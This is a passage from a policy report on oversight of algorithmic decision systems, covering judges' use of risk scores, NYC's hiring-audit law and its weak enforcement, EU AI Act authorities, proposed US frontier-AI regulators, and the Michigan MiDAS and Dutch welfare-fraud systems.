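In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly, which still applied when the consultation closed in April. The ministry proposed to concentrate on evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, because making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message or digital photo would slow down trials for little benefit. That distinction is sensible, but a new rule would help defendants only if they could also get the error records and someone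 who could read them.

### Judges who receive risk scores

Many US judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. If legal training and independence were enough for good oversight, judges would be among the best users of these scores, but the evidence on how well they use them is mixed.

In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk score in every pretrial decision. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose a little. The scores had no effect on racial gaps in detention once Stevenson accounted for differing regional trends.

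Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges use risk scores for sentencing rather than for pretrial release. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raised the risk score, but judges have traditionally seen it as a reason for mercy, so some of these overrides reflected disagreement about the purpose of sentencing rather than a failure to understand the score.

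Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to measure whether overrides improve bail decisions. This is hard because nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. Cases go to judges more or less at random, so the researchers used differences between lenient and strict judges to help estimate the missing outcomes. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information it did not have, and they reacted less to dramatic recent events.

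*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received a score calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by some of the same researchers, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), found that the scores did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse.

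That last result seems to conflict with the finding that most judges should override less. But the studies covered different places, tools and measures of error, so a court can't assume that either result applies to its own judges. To find out, it would have to compare each judge's overrides with what happened next, which few courts do.

Incentives are part of the problem. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger or lose an election, while nobody learns that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Giving the judge a risk score does not change these incentives. Judges also rarely find out how their past decisions turned out, so years on the bench may not make them better at prediction. Showing judges what happened when they overrode the score would be inexpensive and might do more good than more training in statistics.

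### Filings written by AI

Courts also have to check AI-written documents that other people submit. Language models can invent court cases with plausible names and page numbers. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such inventions. During 2025 the rate of new entries rose from a few a month to several a day, and the total passed 1,000 in the first half of 2026. The true number of affected filings is higher, because the database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

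Checking citations takes time even when all of them are real. If a court gets 200 filings a week with ten citations each, and each citation takes five minutes to look up, the work comes to about 167 hours a week, or nearly five full-time staff. Courts can make mistakes of this kind too. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors, and later explained that their staff had used AI to draft them.

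Many of the people who file citations invented by AI tools have no lawyer. The same tools could help a welfare recipient understand a debt notice and write a clear appeal, help that most Robodebt victims never got. But if many more people appeal, a tribunal with the same staff will take longer to decide each case or examine it less carefully.

### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

Courts have sometimes stopped a whole system. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined tax, benefit, housing and other records from many government bodies to flag people for fraud investigations. Cities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system.

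Several things made this possible. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest. A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by a large trade union and two well-known writers, could therefore bring the case without first finding someone SyRI had wrongly accused. The coalition challenged the legislation instead of one decision, so the government could not end the case by cancelling a debt. Dutch courts can also refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a human rights treaty, whereas Australian courts have no comparable power over federal laws.

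The court also dealt with secrecy differently from the one in *Loomis*. When the Dutch government refused to disclose the risk model, the judges held the refusal against it. The state had to justify such a large intrusion into people's privacy, and nobody could verify its claims, so the judges did not need to understand the model or prove that it discriminated. This approach suits courts, which are better at judging whether a government has justified its actions than at testing software.

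SyRI was also fairly easy to give up. *De Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet uncovered any fraud, whereas the Australian government had budgeted for large savings from Robodebt. The ruling did not stop the Dutch Parliament from trying again. In 2024 the Senate approved a law that lets public bodies and some companies pool data to fight crime and fraud, and its opponents called it "Super SyRI".

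## Regulators with laws they cannot yet enforce

A regulator can look for violations itself, whereas a court has to wait for someone to sue, as the Dutch coalition did over SyRI. To enforce a law on algorithms, a regulator has to find out which organisations the law covers, obtain evidence of what their software does, decide whether the software breaks the law, and impose a remedy such as a fine or an order to stop.

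Many regulators rely mainly on complaints from the public to find violations. That works when people can see a violation for themselves. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 525 complaints about protected time off in 2025. A worker whose boss refuses a sick day knows it happened. But an applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether a person or a program read the application, and can't know how the program treated other applicants.

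In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, settled its first case over hiring software. The case began when a woman rejected by an online tutoring company applied again, changing only her date of birth to appear younger, and was offered an interview. The software followed a fixed rule that rejected older applicants, so one extra application exposed it. The same test would reveal little about a statistical model that weighs dozens of features and lowers an older person's score only slightly.

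### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that helps choose people for jobs or promotions.

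An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, according to the city's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer need not provide one unless a different law, such as a disability law, requires it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

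The audit centres on the impact ratio. For each group, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the highest share for any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing the Audits* that missing data can change the ratio.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
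| Sex not stated | 100 | 20 | 20% | Not calculated |

US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.90 is above that threshold, but it would fall to 0.73 if all 100 people who didn't state their sex were women, because the tool would then have selected 110 of 300 women, or 37 percent.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss differences that matter to applicants. An employer with hundreds of applicants may interview only the top 5 percent, and one group could supply nearly everyone in that 5 percent even if half of each group scored above the median.

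Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure as evidence, so an employer with a bad result may decide that publishing nothing is safer. It could owe at most $547,500 for one violation lasting a whole year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

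### What a missing audit means

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and the references 30 percent each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the law no longer applies, though the same software still affects who gets the job. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

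For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied what job seekers could see of the law's effects in its first months. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the definition did not cover its tool. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have hidden a bad result, send its notices by email, or have put the documents where nobody could find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up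 survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had held back from using them for New York jobs, so the law had at least some effect.

The published audits were nearly all favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. The published results therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

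The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and about a third of them had no New York jobs open at the time. But Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits in a much longer search. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours, they had found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

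A small change to the law would let the department learn something from an employer's silence. The city could require every large employer to file a one-page statement each year saying whether it uses scoring software in hiring, how much weight the score gets and where to find the audit. A false statement would then be a violation that an inspector could prove, and the department would have a list of employers to sample at random.

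### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, State Comptroller DiNapoli's office published audit 2024-N-6, on how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

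According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies posted the results. Nobody has established how many were real. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so they were probably among those trying hardest to comply. The sample did not include companies that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

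Very few people had complained, and the auditors found one reason when they called the city's 311 helpline themselves. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring software never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. If a faulty tool wrongly rejected 10,000 people, 5 percent of them learned that software was involved, and one in ten of those called 311, there would be 50 callers. With one call in four getting through, the department would hear from 12 or 13 of them. The 5 percent and one-in-ten figures are guesses, and generous ones, because Wright and colleagues found posted notices from few employers.

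The department had never been equipped for the job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its then head told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources. Its labour standards office, which may or may not handle Local Law 144, had 13 investigators at the end of 2025 and received 2,494 complaints that year, about 192 for each investigator. An office with that caseload can easily neglect a law that produces hardly any complaints.

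Lack of money does not explain everything, though. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help in judging tools and audits, but it mostly used neither. Its legal authority is also unclear. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the state auditors concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. Either way, the department needs no special power to read the audits that companies publish.

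The department accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office and closer reviews of bias audits. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations, although it might look at some. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had declined to collect the evidence that would settle the question.

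Enforcement still seemed quiet in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to assume they were safe. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress the risk of enforcement to clients, but the department did lack a team of analysts when it reviewed the 32 companies.

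### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulators far more power and far more work than New York's regulators have. It bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, grading pupils, deciding on benefits and many kinds of policing. Companies that sell such systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. National market surveillance authorities, the same type of body that checks toys and machinery, enforce most of these rules. They can demand documents, training data and, under certain conditions, source code.

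Article 70 of the Act requires each country to give its authorities adequate money, technology and staff, including enough people with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of staff. *The AI Act*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists 18 tasks that countries must complete to set up their systems and 55 categories of later enforcement work.

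EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some high-risk products. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a week before the deadline, some had not finished. The Future of Life Institute counted again on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

| Progress by June 2026 | Countries | Examples |
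|---|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | 9 | Italy, Denmark, Finland, Ireland |
| One designated, or plans announced | 12 | Germany, France, Spain, Poland |
| Neither designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Greece |

The nine countries that had finished have only about a fifth of the EU's population. Of the five largest countries, only Italy had designated both. Poland's lower house had passed its law six days earlier, and Germany's bill was going through parliament, so the count has probably risen since.

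The official list of contact points was shorter still. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed one each for eight countries, marking three as awaiting a final national decision. The Commission can take a country to court for failing to designate an authority, but it could have more trouble proving that an authority has too few staff, since the Act doesn't define "adequate" staffing. Neither the Commission's list nor the institute's tracker records budgets or numbers of inspectors, so a country counts as finished even if nobody at its authority can test a model.

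The Act requires authorities to act independently and without bias, but Hungary gave the role to its minister for enterprise development. A minister responsible for helping businesses grow may be reluctant to fine them.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* appears to contradict this, reporting that countries had complied and notified about 2,000 authorities. The sources differ mostly because they count different things. The 2,000 include bodies that already regulate 38 types of product, from lifts to fireworks, and will have to deal with AI in those products. One is Greece's Hellenic Recycling Agency, though Greece had not yet appointed either of its main AI authorities in June. CMS doubts that most of these bodies could understand a system's source code if they obtained it.

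The EU also relies on complaints from the public, which the Commission's page says will be "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, but a rejected applicant in Vienna will have as much trouble finding such grounds as one in New York, and in June Austria had no designated authority to receive the complaint.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus". Technical standards for the rules were late, and companies complained that they could not prepare without them. Postponement would also give slow governments time to hire inspectors. But the Act's bans are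 already in force, so a country without an authority to enforce them is already late.

### The case for existing regulators

Many people think that regulators with long experience of an industry can handle its algorithms, and that a new AI body would duplicate their work. CMS argues convincingly that a central bank can't supervise lending without supervising the software that makes lending decisions, so splitting the two jobs would give each regulator an incomplete view of lending. Ireland has followed this approach by giving the AI Act's powers to 15 existing bodies.

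Dickinson's argument that old laws already cover new technology applies to hiring software too. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already sets the right test for any screening method, which is whether it measures what the job requires. She explains that the Act's rules on disparate impact cover practices that shut out qualified members of a group without good reason, even unintentionally. Levine also favours this approach, and in October 2026 he set out a city strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

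But an old law works only as well as the agency enforces it. Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate impact rules. A state can protect itself against such changes by writing its own law, as Illinois did. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI for decisions about jobs. The state's human rights department was supposed to specify how employers must give this notice, but by mid-June it had postponed the rules.

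New York's experience supports a narrower version of the argument, that a sector regulator is likely to do well when the new law requires judgments it already makes for other reasons and when somebody pays for the technical staff it lacks. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection already had investigators, lawyers and subpoenas, but it could not do the job because it specialized in neither AI nor discrimination. The city's Commission on Human Rights, which handles discrimination in hiring, would at least have known what a suspicious impact ratio looks like.

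### Government bodies for frontier AI

No sector regulator is clearly responsible for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because the same model can write software, advise patients and screen job applicants. Three governments have set up specialised bodies with very different powers.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
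|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can impose fines | No statutory powers; tests models by agreement | Congress has given it no power to license or block models; tests by agreement |
| Early size or funding | More than 125 staff in 2025 | £100 million announced in 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024 |

The size figures are old and measure different things, so they are only a rough guide. The two funding figures are for the bodies' predecessors, which had other names.

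The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model's developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The digital omnibus would centralise more enforcement in the office. That makes sense for a handful of large developers, because 27 national authorities would otherwise have to investigate them separately. But the office also writes guidelines and codes of practice, and promotes European AI, so only some of its staff supervise models.

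The British and American bodies can get access to models more easily in one respect, because a developer that volunteers for testing has less reason to withhold help than one that expects a fine. But the developer can decide which model to submit, when, and for how long, and the testers can't stop a release that worries them.

#### The US bills

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

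| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Makes developers liable for unintended actions of their models that affect third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July that relied on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Supporters see this approach as the way for oversight to keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for results, will work better than fixed rules written into law, which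 he said won't work.

Local Law 144 created such a market. Employers chose and paid the auditors, who could work only with the data they received, and the regulator could not tell a good audit from a bad one. Verifiers of frontier models could be better paid and more expert, but someone in government would still have to check them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments itself faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

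That would require a much stronger CAISI. The institute points out that the agency can enforce a requirement to test models before release only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If five developers each submit four models or major updates a year, and the agency can assess one a month, it will have finished 12 by the end of the first year and have eight waiting.

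What happens to those eight models depends on how Congress writes the law. If models need approval before release, developers have to wait, and so does everyone who would have benefited from a better medical or scientific tool. If developers may release a model unless the agency objects, all eight reach the public untested. The concern that regulation will hold back useful systems therefore applies most strongly to an approval law with a small budget. That concern is influential in Washington. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, worries about overregulation have led the federal government to oppose state laws on frontier AI, although agreement is growing that developers should at least adopt and publish safety frameworks. Someone who opposes delay might reasonably prefer a well-funded regulator with a deadline for each decision to a cheap one without deadlines.

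The SAFE AI Act, which would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, allows time to prepare. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The regulator would then have to assess models several generations newer than those the bill's drafters had in mind.

New York City had slightly longer, almost 19 months, between passing Local Law 144 and enforcing it. The department spent much of that time writing rules and consulting employers, auditors and civil rights groups, and had no new money to hire people who understood the audits. Congress could avoid this by funding the regulator's staff and test equipment from the day the bill becomes law and delaying only the duties on companies.

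## Do weak institutions or faulty systems cause the harm?

New York's consumer department lacked the experts and money to enforce the law on hiring software. A better-equipped department might have protected applicants, but more staff help only if a shortage of staff is causing the harm. If a system is wrong for its task, extra inspectors may do little except record its failures, and a government that wants the results it is getting can ignore the inspectors.

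### Three explanations

People who blame weak institutions see most software faults as ordinary mistakes that a competent office would catch. Lawrence, Cui and Ho took roughly this view of the US government when they argued that federal agencies neglected their AI duties mainly because they lacked leadership and resources.

Others blame the product. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They complain that even critics of AI argue about fairness and transparency as if the software worked. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they took 283 in which the technology itself had failed and sorted the failures into four kinds.

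| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering | Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after discarding two-thirds of its records as faulty |
| After deployment | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication | Amazon promoted facial recognition to police at confidence thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, then said they should use 95 or 99 |

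This collection can't show that faulty products do more harm than weak institutions, because Raji and colleagues set out to describe product failures. Several of their examples also involve weak institutions. Officers in Las Vegas chose the bad photos, and the Idaho staff who heard appeals said that questioning the formula was beyond their authority and expertise.

A British case in the same paper involves all three explanations. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English tests on behalf of foreign students. It classed 97 percent of 58,459 tests as suspicious, and 58 percent as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate between 1 and 30 percent. About 12,500 people appealed against immigration decisions, and 3,600 won.

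*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower argument about design. It lists seven flaws in systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person.

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave a school because the family is moving, and extra tutoring won't change that.
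2. The data measure something other than what the institution cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge. One US bail tool learned from 1.5 million cases, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data.
4. Much of what happens to people is unpredictable.
5. Error rates differ between groups in ways that adjusting the model can't fully fix.
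6. Explaining decisions and hearing appeals properly takes so much work that it cancels the promised savings.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems they studied, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child welfare tool. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. Their findings are a good reason to demand proof from developers, but they don't show that every such system fails. The researchers chose consequential systems with enough documentation to criticise, and much of the evidence is indirect. Their definition of these systems excludes software that applies hand-written rules, so the argument does not cover Robodebt.

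The sixth flaw connects design to institutions. If a tool saves money only when nobody pays for explanations and appeals, weak oversight helps make it attractive. Wang and colleagues add that demand for these tools often comes from institutions already short of resources and public trust.

The third explanation is that governments cut the checks on purpose. Its best-known advocate is the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* (2018) argues that automated welfare systems continue a long history of policing and punishing the poor. Indiana replaced much of its local casework with private call centres and treated missing paperwork as a refusal to cooperate. Raji and colleagues cite Eubanks's finding that denials of benefits rose by 54 percent and that the governor kept the system, which was part of a $1.4 billion contract. But the state cancelled the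 contract in 2009, which suggests that the governor had not got the result he wanted.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test how much the institution matters by comparing institutions that use the same system. Epic's original sepsis model performed better at some hospitals than at others, and judges who see the same kind of risk score differ in how well they override it. They can also test how much the system matters by changing it within a single institution. Neither test can show whether the harm came from a policy choice. That requires evidence of what officials knew, what else they could have done and how they responded to warnings.

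Even perfect tests would not divide the blame neatly, because the causes multiply:

uncorrected errors = decisions × error rate × share of errors not corrected

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, gets 20 percent wrong, and the institution fails to correct 80 percent of the mistakes.

| | Calculation | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 × 20% × 80% | 160 |
| Halve the error rate | 1,000 × 10% × 80% | 80 |
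| Halve the share not corrected | 1,000 × 20% × 40% | 80 |
| Do both | 1,000 × 10% × 40% | 40 |

If the agency improves the software first, better software is credited with removing 80 errors and better correction with removing 40. If it improves correction first, the numbers are reversed. Either perfect software or perfect correction would have prevented all 160, so it makes no sense to say the software was, for example, 60 percent to blame.

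Governments usually choose the number of decisions, so policy affects that part of the formula. Policy also affects how much each error hurts, which the formula leaves out. The factors are not always independent. A confusing letter can lead to wrong findings because people don't answer it, and it can also keep them from appealing.

### How MiDAS found fraud in Michigan

The closest comparison to Robodebt is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013. It cost $47 million and followed fixed rules. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." The ruling describes the system's steps.

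1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If the claimant did not answer in time, the rules produced a finding of intentional fraud. Some answers had the same effect, even if the person denied any intent.
4. MiDAS issued the notices and demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
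5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state took tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged income, spreading it over the weeks of a quarter. Its penalties were much harsher than Robodebt's 10 percent. Patti Jo Cahoo got a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095 after she failed to answer a questionnaire in her online account. She said she had not seen the questionnaire, which the agency posted almost a year after she stopped collecting benefits.

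The software had more ordinary faults too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the agency lost or corrupted records when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe, and that MiDAS could not read some faxed forms. MiDAS accused one landscaping worker of fraud even though he had correctly reported that he quit his job.

In 2012, the year before the launch, the agency cut about 400 of its roughly 1,200 workers. Bridge Michigan reports that the computer in essence replaced them. That may describe the effect, but the state attributed the layoffs to lower federal funding, which had dropped because caseloads had halved since 2009 (Associated Press, *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off*, 2012). If claims halved and staff fell by a third, the agency might even have had more workers per claim than during the recession.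 But service was already poor. Michigan Public (2012) quotes a laid-off examiner who called the agency 15 times about his own claim before anyone answered.

### Did staff make the findings more accurate?

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The review's first results suggested that human involvement had made a very large difference.

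| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Partial count | 93% of 22,427 findings reversed | 47.5% of 14,454 findings reversed |
| Final count, August 2017 | 85% of 40,195 findings reversed | 44% of 22,589 findings reversed |

The first figure comes from an Associated Press (2017) report. The others come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and its final announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The widely quoted 93 percent was not the final figure. If the final 40,195 findings include all of the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest, so the first batch was worse than the rest.

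A person may also still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The difference still matters because a finding of fraud can multiply the debt by five.

In the table, the error rate is half as high when staff handled the cases, but the cases were not assigned at random, so the difference may not show the effect of changing the institution while keeping the system fixed. Staff may have handled more cases in which the claimant had replied, which would make the right answer easier to find. Or they may have received the harder cases, and then the table would understate how much they helped.

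It is also unclear how much checking the staff did. They could make fraud findings themselves, but the court found that they applied the same decision rules as the computer. An examiner opened Cahoo's case by hand, but under the rules her failure to respond still led to a finding of fraud. To measure the value of human judgement, the agency would have had to send a random half of its flagged cases to investigators who were free to depart from the rules.

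In the partial count, income averaging caused 72 percent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, or about 4,950 of 6,872. Without those cases, the reversal rate falls from 47.5 to about 20 percent. So one design fault caused most of the mistakes that staff failed to catch. Some of those claimants may still have been working while they collected benefits, because the agency reversed these findings whenever the employer did not supply weekly wages, and many employers did not.

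Averaging was both a design fault and a failure of review. These errors would have been prevented if averaging had been removed from the rules or if an examiner had insisted on weekly wage records. The missing faxes also involved both a design fault and a failure of review, as a person could have looked them up.

The software remained faulty after the agency put people back in charge. In June 2020, almost five years after the automatic findings ended, the agency's director told lawmakers that MiDAS still flagged too many cases for staff to investigate. "To some extent, that system shoots us in the foot," he said, according to Bridge Michigan. Investigating false flags leaves staff less time to identify others. In 2023 the agency signed a contract with Deloitte to replace MiDAS (*New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023).

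### What the courts decided about MiDAS

In a 2017 federal settlement, the agency agreed to suspend collections based on automatic findings and to review those findings. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer detected a discrepancy. A class action in state court failed at first because the claimants had supposedly sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, ruling that the six-month limit began when the state took people's money (Detroit Free Press, *Michigan residents falsely accused of jobless fraud can sue, Supreme Court says*, 2019). In 2022 the same court allowed the claimants to seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The Ford School (2024), a public policy school at the University of Michigan, cites a settlement of $20 million. This was in addition to the $20.8 million in refunds that the agency announced in 2017.

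Another group of claimants sued the contractors and several officials in federal court. Two companies argued that the state had made the decisions and they had merely helped. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this as a reason to end the case before trial, because several parties can each contribute to the same injury. It quoted the line "MiDAS did not create itself" from an earlier appeal ruling. The judge was applying the same logic as the formula above, that a company can be a cause of the whole harm without being the only one.

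In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of any clearly established law. By then the class action had shrunk to four people. The ruling protected the supervisors from paying damages, but the court did not find that MiDAS had worked properly.

### Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

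The Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a machine-learning model to choose whom to investigate for welfare fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model, code and training data. It later took part in an investigation of Amsterdam's model, published as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

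| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam's "Smart Check" |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | About 30,000 residents on welfare | New applicants |
| Inputs | 315, including age, gender and language | 15, leaving out age, gender and nationality |
| Use | 2017 to 2021, about 1,000 investigations a year | A pilot in 2023, nearly 1,600 applications |
| Bias testing | City wrote a test but did not use it; later checks found bias | Before and during the pilot |
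| Accuracy | 50 percent better than random selection | No better than caseworkers |

Rotterdam found rule violations, including honest mistakes, in about 21 percent of the people it chose at random. If the model was 50 percent better than random selection, about 32 percent of the people it picked had broken a rule. In 1,000 investigations, officials would then have found about 105 more violations than by choosing people at random, but they would have investigated about 680 people without finding any violation. Some investigations involved home visits.

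The model also learned from a badly skewed sample. Age influenced the score more than anything else, and young people got higher scores, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size as the training data would have included about 880. When Lighthouse Reports changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. The city changed the inputs four times before it abandoned the model.

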